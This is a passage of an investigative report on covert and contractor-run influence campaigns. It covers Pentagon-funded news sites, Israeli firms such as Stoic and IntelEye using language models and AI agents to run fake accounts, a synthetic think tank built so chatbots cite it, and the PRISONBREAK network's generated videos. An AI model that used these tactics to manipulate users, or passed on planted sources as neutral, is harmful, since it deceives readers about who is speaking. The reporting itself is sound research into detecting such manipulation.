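The main X accounts of the seven sites received more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario, the Latin American outlet, received more than 56 million of those on 227 tweets, or about 247,000 per tweet. Its English-language account posted similar material 135 times and received a total of 2,426 views, about 18 per tweet.

DiResta infers that somebody paid to promote the posts on X, though she could not confirm it because X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements. Accounts with tiny followings would get hundreds of thousands of views for a post, sometimes millions, and then fall back to almost none. If readers had been spreading the posts, she should have found many people sharing them, but her search found only several dozen outside accounts that had ever linked to any of the sites. She also saw no obvious botnet, and the people who replied seemed real.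 GDIT was certainly advertising the sites on Google, and ads for several of them ran on Meta too, so paid promotion on X is by far the best explanation.

A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and the sites gained few regular readers this way. At the time of Biddle's report, Al-Fassel had about 2,400 followers on X and Pishtaz News had 132, many of them apparently spam accounts. Al-Fassel did better on YouTube, where one video promising foreign investment in Gaza had nearly 1.7 million views.

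Meta's advertising archive partly shows the intended audiences. Al-Fassel ran separate campaigns for Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt. Kontur Novosti aimed its advertisements at Ukrainian regions, including Kharkiv and Dnipropetrovsk, presumably to reach Russian speakers near the front. Other advertisements were harmless filler, such as a BlueShift item on Indian traditions about the moon. Meta flagged several of the advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer.

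Missing disclaimers are a much smaller offence than coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). An outlet that posts under its own name and pays for its reach doesn't obviously break Meta's rule against CIB, even if it discloses little about its owner. If the Pentagon has switched from personas to advertisements, much of this work will no longer appear in takedown records.

The embarrassment of 2022 may have caused the change, a possibility DiResta raises. The dates fit, since the Pentagon reviewed its clandestine online work that autumn and at least three of the sites were publishing by the following year. But her evidence covers only how these seven sites found their readers, so it doesn't show whether the armed forces have given up fake accounts or are running better ones that nobody has detected.

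### Accurate facts, slanted stories

After Entorno Diario closed, DiResta recovered from web archives the text of 553 of its articles, dated July 2023 to September 2025. About 70% mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none seemed to portray China's activities in Latin America favorably.

She then checked 42 articles that had circulated on X, using two language models and her own reading. The events they described had happened, and almost all their sources were real. She found only one major factual error, in an article that confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. This is a good record for propaganda, probably partly because about a third of the 553 articles came from the news agency AFP.

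The writers slanted their coverage through the stories they chose and the facts they put side by side. One article connected the fatal stabbing of a woman in Bogotá with a hospital that PowerChina was more than two years late in building. An ambulance had taken her to a hospital further away because that one wasn't ready. Both facts are true, but connecting them encouraged readers to blame a Chinese builder for the murder. Another article had a headline about links between Colombian guerrillas and China, but its text was about smuggled ore that would have passed through several intermediaries before reaching a presumably Chinese buyer.

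The audit covered only Entorno Diario, so its findings can't be assumed to hold for the other outlets, particularly in wartime. During the 2026 war with Iran, Al-Fassel described Yemen's Houthis as "largely disintegrated" a day before they fired cruise missiles at Israel. It reported Iranian threats against the American University of Beirut without mentioning that the threats followed American and Israeli strikes on Iranian schools. Umud Shokri, an energy analyst whom Al-Fassel had quoted in 2025, told The Intercept that he had never spoken to the site and hadn't known of its link to the US government. On 27 March, Pishtaz News stopped posing as a news outlet and told its readers on X, in Farsi, "You will be systematically annihilated." These examples show that not every outlet in the network was as accurate as Entorno Diario, but Biddle chose them to make a point and did not check a sample,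 so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

### Why Grok missed the sponsor

Some people who saw the promoted posts were suspicious. One asked, in Spanish, who was paying to advertise the tweet. Others asked Grok, the AI assistant built into X. DiResta counted about 31 Grok replies to 24 users under Entorno Diario's posts, on subjects from Chinese spying in Cuba to fighter jets. One user examined the claim that Chinese demand was destroying Bolivia's forests and concluded that cattle were the main cause.

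Grok did not identify a site as American-funded in any of the replies DiResta read. Users had mostly asked it whether a particular claim was true, and with articles as accurate as Entorno Diario's, the answer would often be yes. To find the sponsor, a search has to start with the outlet's "About" page and advertising records. One user did ask about a source, asking Grok three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". X users also attached a correction to an Entorno Diario post that blamed bot farms run by supporters of a government, without naming Washington. DiResta found only one user in the whole network who correctly identified the American funding.

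Specialists also missed it or thought it unimportant. A 2024 article in the journal *Survival* cited Al-Fassel on the Houthis, and an annual report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency relied partly on an Al-Fassel article about the Islamic State.

### Journalists nobody can find

The sites may still use a few fake personas as writers, if not as promoters. DiResta collected 55 bylines from the seven sites and could not verify 31 of them. Some of the other names belonged to real journalists, including contributors to Voice of America and other US-funded broadcasters. Six names appeared on more than one site, which suggests that the supposedly separate outlets share editorial staff.

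An unverified byline may belong to a real writer. A freelancer may have no other published work, and a writer who criticises Iran's government may need a pseudonym to stay safe. But some of the names look like jokes. One is the Chinese name of the cartoon cat Garfield, and another, Aurora Lane, belongs to a journalist in the film *Passengers*.

A stronger candidate for a synthetic persona appeared in January 2026, when a man in a blue blazer read the news in Arabic on Al-Fassel's YouTube channel. Sejin Paik, who studies deepfakes at Georgetown University, told The Intercept that he was probably AI-generated, mainly because he rarely blinked. Zuzanna Wojciak of the human rights group Witness agreed, citing oddities in his skin, hands and teeth. Both based their opinions on watching the video, and neither the site nor the Pentagon has confirmed them. He is the only suspected AI-generated newscaster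 that anyone has reported finding on the seven sites.

### What special operations commands asked for

American special operations commands have said they want much more than one probable fake newscaster. In 2023 SOCOM expressed interest in deepfakes for influence operations and "digital deception". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) revealed a 76-page list of technologies wanted by Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which handles the most secret missions. One entry, *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*, is a request for "convincing online personas" of people who do not exist. Each would have a face, selfie videos with matching backgrounds and sound, and, on request, photographs good enough for government identification. The faces had to pass inspection by both people and software.

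The entry lists the purpose as gathering information from public online forums, so the personas were, at least on paper, for watching people rather than persuading them. An operator who can read a forum under a false name can also post in it, but the number of images requested also suggests that the purpose was surveillance. JSOC wanted at least five sets of facial images and ideally ten, which would suit a small number of durable cover identities but would be too few to fake a crowd.

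SOCOM's next request was openly about influence and much more ambitious. The Intercept (2025) obtained a document listing technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM wanted AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". These agents are language models connected to software so that they can carry out tasks with little supervision. They would collect online posts, reply to them, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material to cite in friendly messages. Planners would test campaigns beforehand on simulated people and models of whole societies.

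In the document, SOCOM also sought access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit the military's messages, so that the program could tailor messages to them. Under that wording, a foreign researcher who exposed a network could become one of its targets. Dan Lessard, a SOCOM spokesman, replied that humans oversee all the command's AI tools and that its online operations do not target the American public.

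William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation told The Intercept that China and Russia already run such campaigns at scale and that countering them probably requires AI too. Brooking expected poor results, because officers who know little about a country may rely on a model whose output confirms what they already believe. He thought AI tended to make these campaigns "stupider, not more effective". Marcellino's argument doesn't answer that objection, since the military could need AI to counter the threat and still use it badly.

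### Requests, contracts and actual use

None of these documents shows that the military bought anything. The 2024 and 2025 requests were wish lists, which describe what a command would like companies to offer without committing it to a purchase. SOCOM also publishes a broad agency announcement, a standing invitation to propose new technology. The command added AI agents to it in the summer of 2025, but the passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* was mainly about unmanned systems.

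A contract would be better evidence, but the known contracts are for other work. Aptima, an American company, announced a first-phase SOCOM award, under a small-business programme, to develop an AI system that tracks how narratives spread and how audiences respond. The system analyses messages but doesn't create personas to deliver them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded several vendors contracts worth up to $200 million each for "frontier AI" in general. No public award matches JSOC's generated people or SOCOM's automated persuaders, and nobody has reported either in use, including during the war with Iran. Secret contracts would not appear in public records, so the lack of a matching award is weak evidence that the work never went ahead.

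Reporters have found simpler AI-generated material in use. Besides the newscaster, Al-Fassel used an AI-generated picture of a futuristic city in its video about Gaza. Both predate the sites' war coverage of March 2026. Biddle described that coverage as articles, polls, military footage and threats, and did not report any AI-generated people in it.

*The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (The Intercept, June 2026) describes the clearest case, a Spanish and English site called La Tilde. The site mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations, including the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It carries the same funding notice as Al-Fassel. Its developers had prepared separate versions for seven countries, including Ecuador and Jamaica.

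A defence official told Biddle that La Tilde belonged to Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in the region. A spokesman for that command answered by sending the text of the site's "About" page. US Southern Command, which oversees American forces there, denied any connection. Both accounts could be true if the special operations command set up the site on its own, but the attribution rests on one unnamed official. GDIT did not respond to questions about the site, and nothing published shows that it was involved.

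The evidence of AI use is stronger for the pictures than for the text. Image files on the site contain traces of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and the name of Antpack, a Colombian marketing firm that worked on the design. Some file names include part of the prompt. For the articles, Biddle relied on Pangram, a detection service that judged several of them partly or wholly machine-written, but such services sometimes flag human writing by mistake. La Tilde publishes its articles without bylines, so it doesn't attribute them to invented journalists.

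Brooking told The Intercept that generating whole news sites on demand could let the military switch to a new country or subject much faster. He was less impressed by this site, which he called "AI all the way down". One of its illustrations showed the White House with several columns missing.

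## Israeli contractors, from Stoic to automated accounts

The Pentagon hired General Dynamics to promote websites that disclosed the Pentagon's funding in small print, but it is often unclear whether any government paid for the covert campaigns run by Israeli firms. Some of these firms also sell to clients abroad, so a network run from Tel Aviv may have no connection to the Israeli state.

### Stoic and the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs

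The best evidence of covert work for an Israeli ministry concerns Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. In October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the Gaza war began, fake accounts posing as Americans started posting pro-Israel comments on X, Facebook and Instagram. The New York Times' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* reported in June 2024 that the campaign used hundreds of these accounts at its peak. The operators focused on members of Congress, particularly Black Democrats such as Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military. They also created three fake English-language news sites.

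In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist at the University of Westminster, said she thought the aim was broadly to divide Black Americans and Palestinians. The choice of lawmakers fits that aim. Other accounts targeted Canadians. In March 2024 DFRLab identified a network that portrayed Canadian Muslims as pushing for a strict version of Islamic law.

In its report for the first quarter of 2024, Meta linked the activity on its services to Stoic. It had removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. The personas included Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and commented under posts by politicians and news organisations. Meta thought a generative model had probably written many of the comments. It banned Stoic and sent the firm a letter demanding that it stop.

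OpenAI closed Stoic's accounts and published its own findings the same week. It called the operation Zero Zeno, after the founder of the Stoic school of philosophy. Stoic had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent personas with biographies that varied by age, gender and location.

The accounts were carelessly made. The Times found some with portraits of Black men but whose profiles described a middle-aged Jewish woman. It also found the same sentence, about having to reconsider one's opinions, in 118 posts that shared pro-Israel articles. A language model could have written a different sentence for each post, so somebody probably pasted in the same one each time or had a program do it.

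Few real people seem to have paid attention. About 500 accounts followed the Facebook Pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. DFRLab found that the fake accounts mostly interacted with one another, and Meta said it had deleted those on its services before they gained traction, Michigan Public reported. But the campaign was still active on X when the Times published its article.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI named a client. The New York Times reported that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which manages Israel's relations with Jews abroad, had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. It verified the ministry's connection to the campaign with four current and former ministry members and with documents. The ministry denied any involvement in the campaign or connection to Stoic.

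The ministry probably did commission the campaign, despite the denial, and the evidence for this is strong. Several people from inside the ministry gave accounts that matched one another and the documents, and the campaign's subject was close to the ministry's work. But the ministry may not have commissioned everything Stoic did. OpenAI found that in May 2024 the firm also began producing comments about India's election, which criticised the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and praised the opposition Congress party. An Israeli ministry responsible for the diaspora had no obvious reason to pay for those. Stoic may have had another client or been trying to attract one.

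### A network with several unnamed clients

Meta's August 2026 report describes a larger network from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators, who also used TikTok, X and their own websites, targeted people in France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States.

Stoic's personas had mostly tried to join conversations under other people's posts. The operators of the 2026 network created their own Pages and Instagram accounts, which posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups and political activists. They supported these main accounts with clusters of cruder, automated ones. Software used an AI platform, which Meta does not name, to generate comments that fitted each post. The automated accounts published these comments under the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular,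 so that the platforms would show them to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts and 32,500 followed its Pages, which are large numbers for an operation that spent about $100 on advertising. The automated accounts that Meta removed could have supplied few of the Instagram followers, since all 1,044 Instagram accounts in the network would have made up only about 0.4% of the total. The other followers could have been real people attracted by the apparent popularity of the posts, or fake accounts that the operation bought. Meta doesn't estimate how many were real.

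The low advertising bill also matters for attribution, because operators who get their reach from automated comments leave Meta fewer payments to trace.

The network's political content served no single cause. Before France's municipal elections in 2026, the network created brands that attacked candidates and warned of the country's "Islamization". It ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in Britain and Australia. It posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and criticised the governments of Angola and Iran. A small cluster of accounts focused on the New York mayoral campaign.

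Meta linked the network to individuals in Israel and assessed it as influence-for-hire, "likely run on behalf of a number of distinct clients", but named neither the clients nor the firm. The content supports this assessment, since it is hard to think of one client with a stake in both Gabon's party politics and French municipal elections. The African work had a precedent in Archimedes Group, a Tel Aviv firm that Facebook banned in 2019, whose targets included Togo and Angola. Meta does not connect that firm with the new network.

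None of this is evidence that the Israeli government ordered the work. The posts aimed at Iranians would have served its interests, but also those of an exile group or a rich opponent of the Islamic Republic. Meta doesn't link them to PRISONBREAK, a separate covert campaign aimed at Iranians. Even if the Israeli government was a client, the posts about Togo wouldn't be evidence of Israeli policy.

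### IntelEye and its thousand working accounts

A month later, an Israeli firm acknowledged using AI agents to run fake accounts but denied that this was an influence operation. On 18 September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) of The New York Times reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built such agents on Chinese language models that anyone can download and modify. US officials told them that this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages, but the reporters called the campaigns crude.

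American intelligence agencies and security experts traced the Israeli activity to two private firms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of NSO Group, the Israeli spyware maker. IntelEye used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

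Maor Sellek, one of IntelEye's founders, told the Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns". He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect it. He said IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, but he said they had little success.

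Sellek's description differs from the general one in that IntelEye bought existing accounts instead of having its agents open new ones. Opening accounts is one of the harder steps because platforms try to block automated sign-ups. Nine out of ten of the bought accounts were still useless. The experiment shows that a small private firm could put about a thousand automated accounts into a national political debate, but not that agents can build a network from nothing.

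The claim that this was research has some support, because the accounts posted on both sides of the Netanyahu question and a candidate who pays for online support does not usually want posts that help his opponents. But a firm might also post on both sides to demonstrate its product to possible customers, or to build up accounts with different political identities for later use. IntelEye tested its automated accounts on real people during an election campaign, though a security company can study such accounts in a closed copy of a social network. Nothing in IntelEye's published statement suggests that those people had agreed to take part.

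The distinction may affect how a platform classifies the case, because a genuine experiment might fall outside Meta's shorter definition of CIB, which requires an aim to manipulate public debate. The firm's motive would have made no difference to somebody arguing with one of the accounts about Netanyahu.

No published evidence shows that an Israeli government body commissioned IntelEye's accounts. There is also no good reason to treat them as part of the network in Meta's August report. IntelEye's accounts discussed Israeli politics, but Meta does not list Israel among the countries the network targeted. Both used automated comments to raise engagement, but that technique is common.

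IntelEye's choice of model also removed one of the checks that had worked against Stoic. OpenAI could close Stoic's accounts because Stoic was using models that ran on OpenAI's computers. Adelson (2026), in ynet's Hebrew report *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, points out that operators run a downloaded model on their own equipment, where no technology company can switch it off. The developer also cannot see the prompts. OpenAI could tell the public that Stoic had generated biographies by age and location, but there may be no comparable outside record of what IntelEye asked its agents to do.

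### A think tank without named researchers

Piro, a New York media company, created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli government. The website, which didn't need fake social media accounts, looks like an American think tank and began publishing reports about Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism in August 2026.

*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises the Guardian's investigation of the site. Between 6 and 14 August the institute published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, 73 of them in two days. The Guardian could find no legal entity of that name in any jurisdiction. The site gives no address and names no staff, and its terms of use refer to the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without identifying the state.

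Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" Many chatbots search the web before they answer, then summarise and cite some of the pages they find. A page is more likely to be selected if it closely matches the question and contains statistics and references. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026) that the Hanover articles had the features that make language models more likely to use a page. Developers might also train later models on the articles.

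Piro's contract does not mention chatbots, but their role is a well-supported inference. The company advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its website offers to write content "engineered for how LLMs [large language models] evaluate credibility". In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Gault (2026) found that the Hanover site also has an llms.txt file, which is meant to make a website easier for language models to read and is of no use to human readers.

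A model probably wrote much of the text as well. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen articles through the detection program GPTZero, which classed 11 as machine-written with high confidence and the twelfth with moderate confidence. Gault tested three with Pangram, the service Biddle had used on La Tilde, and it classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Such programs make mistakes, but these two agreed. The speed of publication is weaker evidence than it seems. One report filed with the US government, the Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), is dated 26 June and has a note that it was updated on 6 August. Piro may have spent weeks preparing material before publishing it all at once, or it may have backdated the reports to make the institute look more established.

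That report also shows how the site can slant a subject while sounding neutral. The report covers 36 YouTube videos with a total of 127.5 million views. A language model flagged 72 statements in the transcripts that seemed to settle a disputed question, and a stricter check reduced these to 50. The report classes 30 of them as favourable to the Palestinian narrative, 19 as favourable to the Israeli one and one as neither. According to the report, these labels show which side a statement favours, not whether it is accurate.

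The result depends heavily on what counts as a disputed question. One of the 30 statements comes from a Guardian video that said Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians in Gaza. The 19 include the commentator Ben Shapiro's assertion that one side has accepted every peace deal offered to it. The casualty figure and the sweeping claim about a century of diplomacy each count as one statement. A chatbot that repeated "30 to 19" would probably leave out how the institute had arrived at the numbers.

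Other reports reuse the same arguments, phrases and sources. The Guardian counted 20 that answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has issued a final verdict. Fifty-five attribute casualty or aid figures, both Israeli and Palestinian, to "a party to the events". One study of antisemitic comments on Facebook appears 454 times across 88 reports. But the reports don't always match the government's positions. Responsible Statecraft found one that called the evidence linking foreign funding of universities to antisemitic incidents weak, although Netanyahu has promoted that theory. Occasional disagreements like this also make the institute look more independent.

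Piro did disclose its client. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence the American public for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file copies of their material and label it. A notice at the foot of each Hanover page says that Piro distributes the material for Havas Media Germany, which is acting for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. The institute cites this notice on its "About" page to argue that the material is not anonymous. It says it leaves out the researchers' names because readers should judge a finding by its sources and because the subject attracts harassment.

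Both reasons would make sense for a real institute, but they don't explain why an advertising campaign needs to call itself one. The notice also does little to inform readers who never visit the page. A person who reads a chatbot's summary of a Hanover report may see the institute's name without the label, just as X users who asked Grok about the Pentagon's websites did not learn who funded them.

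The filings may also be incomplete, although the "About" page says Piro files every report with the Justice Department. By 14 August the site had 124 reports, but the highest-numbered item of informational material from Piro in the FARA register was 38. By 4 September the numbering had reached 60. A single filing could contain several reports, so this does not prove that any are missing, but the report on YouTube videos was filed on its own.

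Published figures for the cost vary because Piro has two work orders. The first, in the US Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot". It sets aside $400,000 for filming and other production and mentions neither a research institute nor chatbots. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel-linked $1 million US media campaign targeting Americans, filings show* reports a second order, dated 20 July, for a $100,000 "Fact Based Content Initiative". Responsible Statecraft gives $900,000 as the payment for Piro's work, while Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes a $100,000 campaign. Judging by the second order's title and date, the $100,000 figure is probably the one for Hanover.

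Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder and a film producer, defended the work in an email to Politico, which broke the story. According to Responsible Statecraft, he described it as publishing accurate, sourced information and correcting false claims about the country. In that statement, he didn't address the institute's appearance. Piro did not reply to Gault.

The site has had at least some of its apparent intended effect. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659*, testers who asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions got answers that cited Hanover material. This shows that the articles can reach chatbot users, but not how often they do or whether the citations changed the answers' content.

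Israel had already paid another contractor for similar work. Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's campaign, has a $46.5 million contract that includes websites designed to influence chatbots. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported that Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, created nine such sites. The team also built an imitation AI platform to test whether it would pick up the sites' content. Success in that test would be weak evidence about real chatbots, but Responsible Statecraft cites a later investigation by the news site Drop Site, which found that real chatbots did use the sites, often without telling users that the sites belonged to an Israeli influence operation.

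### Who answers for a contractor's work

An AI company can see what a contractor asks its models to write but, like a platform, doesn't normally see the contract. Meta and OpenAI both identified Stoic, using separate data, but could not tell the public who had hired it. The ministry's role came out because people who had worked there talked to a reporter. In the 2026 case, Meta had evidence of several clients but didn't name even the contractor, so journalists didn't know which company's former employees or customers to look for.

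Contractors also make it harder to tell from a network's posts who sponsored them. When soldiers run a network, its messages usually reflect what their own side wants. A commercial firm may promote one party in Togo, attack another in France and practise on an election at home, possibly with the same software and staff. Investigators who proved that a government had paid for one of these campaigns would still have to find out who paid for the next. Anyone who assumed that an Israeli network served the Israeli state would blame Netanyahu's government for posts that a Gabonese politician may have bought.

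A government that hires a firm can also deny the work more easily. The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs could say that it had no connection to Stoic because the accounts and AI subscriptions belonged to the firm. The Pentagon made a similar distinction when its spokesman said the military was "not responsible" for posts aimed at Filipinos but would not discuss its contractors. IntelEye's claim that it was doing defensive research is at least plausible for a security company, but it would be much less plausible from a ministry caught with 10,000 fake accounts.

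When a platform does act, it penalizes the contractor. Meta banned Stoic, but platforms cannot stop a ministry from hiring another firm. The contractor may also find a way around the ban. In the same August 2026 report, Meta notes that spyware vendors have reappeared under new names and subsidiaries after governments sanctioned them or companies sued them. A marketing firm could do this more cheaply, because it needs little more than staff, accounts and a language model.

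Compulsory disclosure deals with part of this problem. Because Piro had to register, anyone can read its work order and the names of the two officials it deals with, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz. Nothing comparable is available for Stoic. But even in Piro's case, the money passes from LaPam through the German branch of a French advertising group to a company in New York. The filings say only that LaPam is acting "on behalf of the State of Israel", so they do not show which ministry wanted a think tank or whether an official approved its reports. *Propaganda by Proxy*, from the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that such middlemen, together with lax enforcement of FARA, make foreign propaganda in the United States hard to trace. The law also relies on contractors to come forward, and a firm that runs invented Americans has a strong reason not to, since registering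 would reveal that they were fake.

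## PRISONBREAK and the 2025 war with Iran

PRISONBREAK was a network of 53 fake X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged other Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) described it in October 2025 for the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research unit that investigates digital threats to human rights. Meta could name Stoic but not its client, while outside researchers could name neither PRISONBREAK's operators nor a client. The main evidence of a government sponsor is the timing of the posts.

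The study focuses on the Twelve-Day War, which began on 13 June 2025 when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

### From 37 accounts to 53

Darren Linvill and his team at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub noticed the network because its accounts were sharing a generated video of an air strike on a Tehran prison. They found 37 accounts that posted at the same hours, used X's website instead of its phone apps, and shared the same content, including identical strings of hashtags. The biographies gave no personal details. The accounts dated from 2023, but almost all of them had posted nothing until January 2025.

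With the Citizen Lab, they found more accounts and examined the whole network's history. About 99.5% of its posts came after the start of January 2025, and the few earlier ones were all reposts. The study puts every join date in 2023, but its list gives February 2025 for one account. According to that list, 23 of the 53 accounts joined in August 2023. Unconnected people are unlikely to sign up in such clusters, stay quiet for more than a year and then all start posting at about the same time.

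This doesn't prove that anyone planned the campaign in 2023. The operators could have bought old accounts from a dealer, as IntelEye later did. A dealer could also explain why about half of the accounts had email addresses at the same domain. The researchers saw only a masked version of the domain, beginning with "b". They could not match it to any common email service and thought it might be private. Independent users would rarely choose the same obscure provider, so the shared domain is strong evidence that those accounts had a common source, but not that the other half did.

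The operators seem to have worked office hours at desks. They made at least 75% of their posts through the desktop site, though most people use X on a phone. Activity rose sharply at 7:00 UTC, fell after 15:00 and was minimal overnight. In summer, 7:00 to 15:00 UTC is 10:00 to 18:00 in Israel and half an hour later in Iran. These hours fit an Israeli office, but they also fit operators anywhere who wanted to reach Iranians while they were awake. The study doesn't break activity down by day of the week, which might have helped to distinguish Israel's Friday and Saturday weekend from the American one.

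### 23 June by the clock

On the day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said the attack killed 80 people. The study quotes Human Rights Watch, which used satellite images, heat data, informed sources and early online posts to place the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18 Tehran time.

| Tehran time | What happened |
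|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes began |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | The PRISONBREAK account @KarNiloufar posted a generated video of a strike on the prison's entrance |
| 12:06 | Another user posted the earliest apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X |
| 12:09 | @TelAviv_Tehran, an account outside the network, posted a different generated video, of the prison burning |
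| 12:18 | The strikes ended |
| 12:36 | PRISONBREAK accounts began telling people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
| About 13:05 | @KarNiloufar repeated the call with a professionally edited video |

Some news reports, including IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, wrongly give 11:52 as the time the generated video was posted, which makes the operators look 13 minutes faster than they were.

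Several international news outlets published the video as real before BBC Persian called it fabricated. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it about an hour after it first appeared and had not retracted the post when the study came out.

The accounts that called people to the prison assured them that "the attack will end now" and "the area is safe". Anyone who obeyed the first calls would have set out for a site that Israel had bombed 18 minutes earlier. Only the edited video drew much response, with 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. It combined generated images with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. Iranian security forces took control of the area that afternoon, and no crowd freed the prisoners. The calls fit Israel's apparent purpose. Israeli officials suggested that the strike was meant to encourage political prisoners to escape and to stir up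 unrest among their supporters, according to Ynetnews' *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution*.

### Foreknowledge or fast work

The researchers found no PRISONBREAK post that announced the attack before it began, so the case that the operators knew in advance depends on how quickly someone could have made the videos. Operators with no warning would have had 48 minutes to learn that Israel was bombing Evin, generate a convincing clip of the entrance exploding and post it, and then another hour to produce the edited video. Fittarelli and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that a third party without advance knowledge could have done this, though they concede that a professional group might conceivably have managed it.

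This probably overstates the difficulty. By mid-2025 anyone could use a commercial model to turn a photograph into a few seconds of video within minutes. The operators could have heard about the explosions by phone or through Telegram before any footage appeared on X. The edited video may have reused material about prison abuse that they already had. Evin was also an obvious subject for a campaign against Iran's government, so the operators could have prepared a clip without knowing when, or whether, Israel would attack the prison.

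Someone in Israel could also have alerted the operators as the bombing began. That would mean the operators had a connection to the Israeli state, but not that they knew of the attack beforehand.

How the researchers found the network also affects what the timing can show. Many people post fakes during a war, and a fake posted while bombs are still falling attracts more attention than one posted the next day. Investigators who start from a striking video are therefore likely to find unusually fast operators, whether or not those operators had advance warning. But two different AI-generated videos of Evin appeared within four minutes of each other, and a polished appeal followed within the hour, so the material was more likely prepared than improvised. A warning from the Israeli side would explain the preparation well, but the timing alone doesn't prove there was one.

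### Generated videos and borrowed pictures

The operators had used AI-generated video before the attack on Evin. On 15 June they told Iranians to withdraw their savings and posted scenes of crowds at cash machines. In one video, a person's body blurs and loses its shape, a common fault in generated footage. Later they shared generated pictures of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in an ambulance, and a video of him stealing water from a baby during that summer's water shortage.

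In August they shared an AI-generated music video in which three well-known Iranian singers, all of whom had been imprisoned for supporting the protests of 2022 and 2023, appear to perform the protest anthem "Baraye". The video changes the lyrics to call for revolution. The rapper Toomaj Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and is missing from another. The YouTube version had only 466 views when the researchers checked. But the video falsely showed real people who still lived in Iran calling for revolt, and an Iranian court had once sentenced Salehi to death.

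The network also faked news from BBC Persian. One account posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC article about officials fleeing the country and claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes. Two fake BBC news videos followed, and one included the generated Evin clip. The BBC told the researchers that it had published none of these items. The study doesn't establish how the operators made the rest of the material, and an ordinary image editor is enough to fake a screenshot.

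Many of the other deceptions were simple edits. From 20 to 22 June the accounts urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m., a form of protest that Iranians had used before. Three accounts passed off recordings that others had posted five or six days earlier as scenes from their own neighbourhoods. Another account posted a video that loops over continuous sound, which seems to come from a clip by Voice of America's Persian service. The posts with balcony videos got between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, about as many as the edited Evin video, so the accounts did not need generated footage to reach people.

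But the view counts are an unreliable measure of the Iranian audience. The operators reposted one another's material and shared it in discussion groups on X, including one whose 17,600 members promise to follow each other back. The researchers suspected that the operators had also paid for promotion. At least one balcony video had more than 25,000 views but few likes or replies.

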